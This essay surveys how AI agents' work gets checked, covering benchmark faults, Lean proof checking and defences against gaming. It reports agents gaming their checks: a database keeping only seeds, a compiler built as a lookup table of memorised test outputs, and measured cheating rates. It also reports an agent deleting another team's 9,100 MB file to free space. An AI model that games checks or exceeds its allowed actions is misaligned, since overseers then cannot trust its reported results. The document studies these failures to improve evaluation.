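The committee adopted several rules as an experiment. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. The STOC call for papers also requires authors to be human, to give their names and to post their papers publicly. Papers must be public partly so that reviewers can use AI to help check them without breaching confidentiality. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the result and the main ideas of the proof.

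The limit and the video both work by making authors give up more for each submission. An AI can draft a paper and prepare the slides, but a person has to learn the argument well enough to present it. Watching every video would take the committee between about 550 and 830 hours, so reviewers aren't required to watch them, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

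That saves time, but the video checks the author's understanding and is a poor check on the theorem. An author may fluently explain a faulty proof, or submit a correct AI-generated proof that they barely follow. The organisers have reason to accept this, because they want speakers who can answer questions in addition to papers that are correct. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true would learn more from a Lean proof.

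A limit on papers per author also can't control the total if many more people submit. The STOC organisers report that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 60,000 papers for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier. ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author, but only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field. This protects reviewers' time but disadvantages newcomers, whose work may be just as good.

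### Professional documents

An agent can draft a contract summary or a fund memo in minutes, but a careful reviewer has to open the source files to check it. De Moura uses the Harvard Business Review's word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but that someone else has to fix later. The person who receives the document may lose more time than the person who requested it saved.

With a rubric, an AI judge can do this checking without a human reader. But experts needed hours to prepare each *MKA* task, and few firms would spend that long on a single memo.

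But many firms write nearly the same document every month. An investment firm with 40 funds could build one program that compares every holding's price and currency with the exchange's records. The program would catch a price in cents entered as rand in any of the year's 480 memos. If it took two eight-hour days to write, that would be about two minutes per memo over the first year. Somebody would still have to judge whether each memo gave the client the right advice.

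### Claims that need a trial or time

When an agent proposes a drug, researchers need five years to find out whether it extends patients' lives over that period. A laboratory can test thousands of other compounds in the meantime, and more computing power makes drugs easier to propose, but neither shortens the wait.

Researchers often use past data as a faster substitute for real-world trials, but it can mislead them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The internal validation took less work than a trial in hospitals because it left out the conditions that mattered.

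Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that clinical trials would limit how quickly AI could cure diseases, even if it found drugs much faster, but ask whether computer simulation or changes to regulation could make drug testing more efficient. Either might shorten planning and approval. Simulation can replace observing patients only after observations of patients have shown that its predictions are right.

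### Whether agents do worse where checking costs more

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks, where they acknowledge rapid progress, and on open-ended ones. To measure performance on open-ended tasks, they have begun giving agents long, messy projects, including AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

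The rejections support the claim of a gap, since agents in the same year proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They are weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would take several rounds of the same test. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however ugly, while reviewers of a paper also want an interesting question, a sound design and clear writing.

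If they are right, agents make more errors where checking is harder, as Wei's "verifier's law" also implies. A company that moves an agent from fixing code to writing market research could not assume that an excellent record on tested code justifies a light review of the research. Under the decision rule, the higher error rate justifies putting more effort into each check, even though the check may catch a smaller share of the errors.

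The table compares the seven kinds of work. Entries with numbers come from the projects described above, and those without are qualitative.

| Kind of work | Producing a result | Building the check | Each use of the check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Years for Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days to write a proof in Lean | Nearly 20 times Mathlib's compile time on 96 cores | Whether the statement is the intended one |
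| Software | Under $20,000 for a 100,000-line compiler | 20 person-years for seL4; four weeks for Signal's core cryptography | Computer time, plus repairs after changes | Requirements missing from the specification |
| Website and computer tasks | One agent run | Writing down the expected final state | A quick database query | Policy violations and effects outside the state inspected |
| Data analysis and scientific code | One agent run plus computing | Saving the data, code and software versions | One rerun | Choices about data and method |
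| Research papers and cited reports | Low and falling | Little for quotations; a Lean translation for proofs | Minutes of reading per citation | Missing sources and the importance of the result |
| Professional documents | Minutes of drafting | Three to eight expert hours per task in *MKA*, including the rubric | Up to 75 minutes for an AI judge with 50 criteria | Anything the rubric omits |
| Claims about future effects | Low for a proposal | Designing and approving a trial | Often years | Effects on people or in conditions outside the trial |

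## Whether passing a check means the task was done

A direct check compares an agent's work with a specification, under conditions that somebody chose. Even if the check never errs, the specification may omit something the user wanted, or the conditions may differ from those in which people will use the work. Critics consider this the main weakness of direct checks.

### A database that did not store its data

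Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had AI agents build key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. They chose key-value stores partly because the correctness rule fits on one line: a read must return the last value written under that key. They expected such a simple rule to leave the agents no room for false improvements.

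After about 12 rounds without progress, an agent's key-value store became about six times faster and still passed its correctness tests. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code. The tests used a standard benchmark that calculates each value from its key and a small seed. The store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value at every read. Its answers in the tests were all correct, but it would have lost real data such as a customer's address, which can't be calculated from a key and a seed.

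Several of the same researchers, including Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley, later used this case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) to explain why accepted software fails. Their *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they write down, and their *model gap* is the difference between the conditions a check assumes and those in actual use. ("Model" here means a description of the program's surroundings, not an AI.) In their view, the store had both gaps, because nobody had written that it must keep arbitrary values and the benchmark supplied predictable ones.

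They also describe an *evaluation gap*, where a check accepts work that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions. The shop's full-price test has this gap, because both the refund rule and the expected conditions cover discounted orders. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap completely but can't close the other two, because it takes the requirements and the assumed conditions as given.

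Suppose that 95% of accepted results meet the written requirements, and that 90% of those also do what the user wanted. Then about 86% of accepted results do both. If proofs replaced the tests, all accepted results would meet the requirements, but only 90% would also do what the user wanted.

Requirements can be incomplete. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a memory budget of 8 GB. Its first working store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. After they added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15% of the memory free. Requirements can also conflict. For example, a strict limit on response time can make it impossible to encrypt every request. And people may discover what they want only when they see the work. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent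 has paid a four-figure one.

The model gap can appear after a check as well as before it. A graphics program may pass every test and run correctly for months, then fail when a driver update leaves it too little memory. Sometimes the assumed conditions were unrealistic from the start. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, compares this to testing a medical device on trained nurses when patients will operate it at home.

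The database is better evidence against tests than against proofs. Liu and colleagues' example specification already requires a read to return the last value written. An attempt to prove that rule for every possible value would have failed, because 16 bytes can't determine an arbitrary 100-byte value. The database could have passed only if someone had limited the theorem to the benchmark's values. So the written requirement was arguably adequate, and the main fault was in the test data.

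### Patches that passed tests but not review

METR measured how often human reviewers disagree with test results on AI-written code. Its March 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a problem description and the project's code, then submits a change, or patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent can't see.

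Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch into the project, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

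The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR divided by 0.68 and reported 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. The gap was about 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports the same gap in human working time. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but that fell to problems of about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged its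 work.

The adjustment is approximate. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published margins don't include. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. These uncertainties cast much more doubt on the size of the gap than on whether there is one, since METR found a gap in all three projects.

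How far the gap counts against the tests depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. They may have found the code poor in quality, for example because it was long-winded, used confusing variable names or ignored the project's conventions. They may also have found that a patch broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The benchmark's tests are meant to establish that a patch solves the problem and leaves existing functions intact, so only the last two complaints contradict a passing result.

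According to The Decoder, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of basic function, so style doesn't explain the whole gap. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

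METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, separates function from style more clearly. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that could be merged unchanged. Of the four that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its core function, three lacked proper documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original human work.

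Four patches are too few to estimate a rate. Krentsel and colleagues cite a larger audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8% of the patches that the benchmark counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. This figure is more reliable for functional failures because anyone can rerun the tests. It is probably too low, though, since the developers' tests also miss some errors.

The maintainers mostly had to read the patches to judge whether they worked, because METR had placed them in old versions of the projects, where the usual automatic tests no longer ran. Some of their complaints about function may have been mistaken, although running the patches could have settled many of them.

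METR cautions that the study doesn't show that agents are incapable of producing acceptable work, because each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches. Newer models may do better, and many have been released in 2026. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the leading model at each date.

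A team that wants a quick fix for its own use can ignore many of the complaints about quality. But for a project with hundreds of contributors, passing the tests is only part of the task, because other people will have to change the code later.

### Faulty tests in benchmarks

METR counted any patch that failed the tests as a failure. To see whether that was fair, the maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed, which covered 27 problems. They found only one problem for which the tests had rejected valid work.

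OpenAI's engineers found far more faults in the same benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes their audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the problems they didn't audit may also have faults.

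An agent can do everything a task description asks and still fail the tests. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that names its function something else fails at once. The description of another task covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also require fixes for two other bugs.

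The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counted tests that would reject some correct solution, while METR counted correct solutions that tests had rejected. A faulty test may reject a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are longer and more realistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details of the code that the request didn't specify. Some requests left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others misled the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a request for a single space when the hidden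 test required two. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work.

Models had reached a score of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must have been broken ones that models still "passed". Models may have passed these because the tests were weak, or because they had seen the original solution.

Outside ordinary programming, a test can also enforce a rule that nobody told the agent. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) had GPT-4o write configuration files that set up cloud servers. After attempts at repair, 14 files still failed an automatic policy check. With the text of the policy added to the request, 11 of the 14 passed. Those files had worked all along, but the policy required particular names. Without the policy text, even a more capable model would have had to guess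 them.

### AI as an auditor of tests

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro also used AI judges to examine direct checks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, based on the requests, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them distinguish a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from nearby files. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision on each task, labelling 200 as broken.

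Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinions before seeing any of the AI's analysis, and they identified 249 broken tasks. "Not broken" was never their most common label for a flagged task, so the AI seems to have raised few false alarms. But if the engineers were right, the agents and the researcher missed at least 49 faulty tasks. The two groups also differed somewhat on what was wrong. The engineers' judgements overlapped with those of the agents' process in 74% of cases for the types of fault that the process reported.

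The engineers and the agents' process differed most over tests that were too weak. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' process in 4.1%. One likely reason is that weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones. A reviewer can spot an overly strict test when a sensible patch fails it, but when a weak test passes a patch, the reviewer has to think of the case that the test omits.

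This limits how far a team can rely on AI to audit its tests. Weak tests accept wrong work, and the agents' process reported them less than half as often as the engineers did. The true number of weak tests may be even higher, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected. Still, a team needs to run an audit like this only once for each version of a test suite, and finding 200 broken tasks is well worth the computing time.

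### Proofs that guarantee nothing

A proof can be valid and still say nothing useful about the work. In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" counts as true whenever *p* is false. Suppose a programmer intends to prove that the refund equals the price paid for every order returned within 30 days, but mixes up two dates and writes a condition that the return came before the purchase. No order meets that condition. The proof then takes three steps:

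1. Assume that an order was returned before the customer bought it.
2. The shop's records never allow this, so the assumption is a contradiction.
3. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the refund is correct.

The same proof would work for a function that paid every customer a million euros. Lean would correctly accept it, because the theorem is true. Lean's list of axioms wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the impossible condition is part of the theorem, not an added axiom.

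Something similar may have decided part of zkSecurity's zkGolf competition in 2026. Entrants build the most efficient zero-knowledge circuits they can and prove them correct in Lean. Such a circuit lets someone show that a calculation is right without revealing the numbers in it. According to *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a team called QED Audit took over the leaderboard with proofs relying on a premise that was never true. The post presents the details as uncertain. If the account is right, the proofs were valid but gave no assurance that the circuits worked.

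A simple precaution is to also prove that at least one case meets the condition. For the refund function, trying this with one ordinary order would be enough to expose the mixed-up dates. The second proof doesn't show that the condition covers every order that matters, though. The collision avoidance proof that Cook described covered some possible flights, but hardly any real ones.

A theorem may also leave its connection to the subject unproved. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes a way of attacking an open question about fluid flow, and Lean has checked every implication in it. But the Lean code contains no fluid equation. Its theorems are about sequences of numbers and functions of time, and only assumptions connect them to the fluid. Some of these assumptions are known results from earlier mathematics, but another, the "positive defect" of the title, is a hypothesis that the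 paper plainly says it does not prove. Someone who read only that "Lean verified the results" could easily think that Lean had verified more than the implications.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations for a moving fluid always keep a smooth flow smooth, and the solution shows that the flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a written proof and a version in Lean. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents reached the result in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

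The official problem has four alternative statements, and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. *The Positive Defect Problem* notes that the question is still open for a fluid without such a force. Lean accepted the theorem and the official wording allows it, but anyone who mainly wanted to know about the unforced fluid still has no answer.

A separate question is whether the Lean version confirms the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differ. They first explain how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that

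x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

together with a faulty proof, which factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that Lean accepted, using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed the claim, but the proof they had asked the model to translate was still wrong.

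An agent in this position keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the agent can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found one departure in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma concerns an equation with a given function *F*, and it limits the size of the solution, N⁻¹F, and of its first *m* derivatives. The two versions are

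paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ is the largest value of *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* + 4, and *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. Adding derivatives of order *m* + 5 can only make the right-hand side larger, so the Lean version is weaker. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms in the Lean proof shrink faster, which requires one more derivative.

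In a second case, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean version differs from the paper in both result and reasoning. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written proof needs the same review as any other. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The article also reports Kevin Buzzard's view that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

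Despite the mismatch, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean. But Lean hasn't checked Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives instead of five, so a mathematician who wants to use that version in another paper has to rely on whoever has read its proof.

AI also helped to find the discrepancies. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used for the Lean version, that they were worried about Lemma 8.6, and it found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes. Because they had pointed it to the lemma, this doesn't show that it would have found the problem alone. They also confirmed its findings by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. That result concerns every possible text, so it is little evidence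 about whether people and AI together can compare one particular proof with its Lean version.

### Whether a specification is easier to inspect than the work

Supporters of direct checks reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the work, so people can inspect it more carefully. These supporters would rather have experts argue over one page of requirements than skim thousands of pages of code.

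The Riemann hypothesis fits this description well, because people only had to examine a short, familiar statement. The reply also holds for the Navier–Stokes theorem if the reader wants only the theorem, because the mismatched lemmas are in the proof, where Lean checks every step, not in the statement that people have to read.

The database is a harder case because its one-line rule was correct. The fault lay in the values that the benchmark supplied, so rereading the rule would not have exposed it. Anyone inspecting a specification therefore has to inspect the assumed conditions too, and these can be much longer than the rule. They may involve the hardware, the other programs on the machine and whatever customers might type.

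Experience with benchmarks also counts against the reply. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for these faults. They kept 500, of which at least 82 were still faulty. These problems were specified by tests and English descriptions, whereas a formal statement has one definite meaning, as Amrollahi and colleagues could point out. That would have prevented the dispute over one space or two, but it would not help reviewers notice a requirement that nobody had written down, since they can read a page closely and still not think of what is missing.

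In METR's study, code quality couldn't be checked by inspecting a page, because each project's standards exist partly in documents, partly in its existing code and partly in its maintainers' heads. The maintainers also turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. If the people with authority to decide disagree, a short specification will either leave out the disputed points or settle them in a way that some of those people reject.

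People can completely specify some small tasks. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its output must equal (x + y) mod 256, the remainder after dividing the sum by 256, and a computer can check this for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If people only want correct sums, passing this check means the task was done. If they also care about the circuit's speed or power consumption, they need to specify requirements for those too.

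For larger tasks, Krentsel and colleagues recommend having reviewers look for a solution that meets the written requirements but is still useless. This works better than rereading the requirements because it gives reviewers a specific thing to look for. AI can help with the search, and anyone can confirm what it finds by running the useless solution through the check. Failing to find such a solution is only weak evidence that the check is sound, as with any review that finds no problems.

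In the shop, such a reviewer might read the two clauses of the refund rule and write a function that pays the right amount each time someone submits the return form. The function enforces the 30-day limit, requires a manager's approval for any refund above €100 and passes a test of every amount. But if a customer clicks the button twice, the function pays twice, and the customer receives €140 for a €70 coat.

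## Whether checks hold when agents optimise against them

A check's false acceptance rate, measured on one sample of work, applies to other work only if that work resembles the sample. An agent that can run the check and revise its work until it passes produces work unlike the sample, which may be correct or may have only faults that the check can't detect. Developers call it *reward hacking* when an agent scores well without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

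### What many attempts do to a small error rate

Suppose the shop's tests accept only 1% of wrong refund functions. If an agent's wrong attempts are independent of one another, the chance that the tests accept at least one of *m* such attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With *f* at 0.01, that is 1% for a single attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for 100.

Retrying does little harm on jobs the agent can do. If every attempt has the same chance of being right, an accepted result is as trustworthy after many attempts as after one, because correct attempts also get more chances to pass. The harm comes from jobs the agent can't do. Suppose the shop hands over 100 jobs, and the agent gets 80 right the first time but can never get the other 20 right. If the tests accept all correct work and 1% of wrong work, one attempt per job yields 80 correct results and an average of 0.2 wrong ones, so more than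 99% of accepted results are correct. If the agent may try each job up to 100 times, the tests accept the same 80 correct results and about 13 wrong ones, so only 86% are correct. A shop that is told only that the tests passed should therefore ask how many attempts it took.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that misreads "price paid" will probably misread it every time, so its hundredth attempt adds little risk beyond the first. But an agent that reads the error messages can get closer to passing with each revision, whether or not its code gets closer to following the refund rule. The chance of a false acceptance then rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula understates the risk.

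### A compiler that memorised its tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which mostly tries one feature at a time, and can run it as often as it likes. The second set consists of held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

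Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

A reference program passes both sets for every task, so the held-out tests are not impossible.

Nearly every agent ended up passing almost all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

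The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run followed an ordinary selection rule, keeping whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the working compiler in favour of the table Codex wrote.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, but that definition is too broad. An honest agent with limited skill would also do worse on tests that combine features, and much of the gap probably reflects unfinished work. Anyone deciding whether to accept the database needs to know about its faults, whatever their cause. The cause still matters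 because an honest agent can fix the faults with more skill or time, while an agent that is only pursuing the score may not.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Anthropic's agents had built in two weeks. Its developers had supervised the work and used a respected suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted faulty programs that a C compiler should reject. The developers' suite had contained only valid programs, so it did not reward the agents for making the compiler reject faulty ones.

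The gap was larger on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

An earlier study by the same team shows the effect of repeated selection most directly. Agents tried to speed up 43 routines that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each routine ran by itself but not whether it sped up the training of a full AI model. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the visible measure but not on the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 rounds of changes to 57.8% after 100. Some of these gains were probably real improvements to routines that take up too little of the total time to matter. Even so, judging the work by the visible measure would have led to more wrong conclusions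 after 100 rounds than after 10.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat when run as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A direct check that measured only free space would have passed this work.

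OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates means little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

These rates measure how often agents cheat, not how often a check accepts cheated work. The scenarios offer a tempting shortcut, which many real tasks don't, and a good check would catch some of the agents that took it. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such chances many times a day. If an agent met 100 a day and cheated on each independently with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat at least once on about 55%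 of days. Gray Swan adds that agents often learn to cheat in training, where developers reward them for passing checks. Even an agent's first attempt at a new task can therefore reflect selection for passing checks.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often a pass reflects a legitimate solution. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

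Agents sometimes cheated by finding a published solution on the internet. These answers were correct, and in ordinary work a customer might be glad of them, but this was cheating because the exercise was meant to test what the agents could do unaided. A pass obtained this way is little evidence of how an agent will do on problems without published solutions.

Other audits found much less cheating, but they may have missed some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds for this reason. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own review tool.

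### A false disproof that two proof checkers accepted

Proof checkers are the strictest direct checks in common use, but in July 2026 two of them, Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda, accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published the proof on 25 July. It was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and was produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

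In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel left out a necessary check, and nanoda made that check but left out a different one. nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. No sound checker can accept a proof of a contradiction, so the kernel had to be at fault, whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report, and Lean's release notes (2026) show that a corrected version came out the same day.

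Kumar's result was bound to attract attention. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* opens by jokingly announcing it as "sensational news". A false theorem in the middle of a proof about refund software would have looked like every other line and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Only specially written code could trigger the bug, so it could not have affected someone writing proofs in the usual way. But an agent rewarded for any proof the checker accepts has a reason to try unusual code, which makes the bug more worrying for checking such an agent than for catching honest mistakes.

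It also matters whether two bugs overlap by chance. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million. That estimate doesn't apply when someone searches for a proof that satisfies both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests instead that models strong enough to find the kernel's bug had recently become available.

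Other discoveries that summer fit Breitner's suggestion. Lean's notes for 22 July 2026 describe a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean accepting an absurdly short proof of the theorem. The company had found the fault, which was outside the kernel, while trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

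Other proof checkers besides Lean have had such bugs. People have found seven in Rocq, and Machine Logic recalls earlier ones in Isabelle. De Moura's answer is to keep the trusted kernel small and have many people write their own versions of it. According to Lean's slides from June 2026, disagreements between two independent kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone. The Collatz case supports this, provided people keep every checker up to date. An up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the disproof while Lean's kernel was still accepting it.

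### Making a check harder to game

Held-out tests would have exposed the lookup-table compiler at once, because an agent can't fit its code to tests it has never seen. They lose this advantage with use. If the shop runs hidden tests on each version and tells the agent to try again after a failure, the retries select for code that passes those tests too, and after 100 rounds the earlier arithmetic applies to them. Keeping back a final set and running it only once avoids this. Similarly, Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

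Showing the agent more of the tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for one database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several tasks. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that has the necessary skill but doesn't know what to aim for.

An agent may also be able to read or edit the check itself. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read, and in some versions edit, a scorer in its own workspace. This doesn't decide the result, because a second evaluator in a separate container recalculates the score from data that the agent doesn't have. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that simple steps to secure the environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative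 reduction of 87.7%, and that the agents still completed as many tasks. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

Thaman also found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. This is consistent with the effect of repeated attempts, since an agent that can't find a right result has more reason to cheat and is more likely to arrive at a wrong result that passes. Securing the tests doesn't fix gaps in what they cover. The lookup-table compiler didn't depend on altering its tests, so it would still have scored 97% if they had been locked.

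A team can look for such weaknesses before an agent finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects past cases of reward hacking, sorts the flaws behind them into eight patterns, and presents a system that has coding agents audit benchmarks for these flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks. A program can detect when an agent uses one, so no AI judge or human reader is needed to establish that it cheated. This direct check will miss any shortcut that the agent invents itself.

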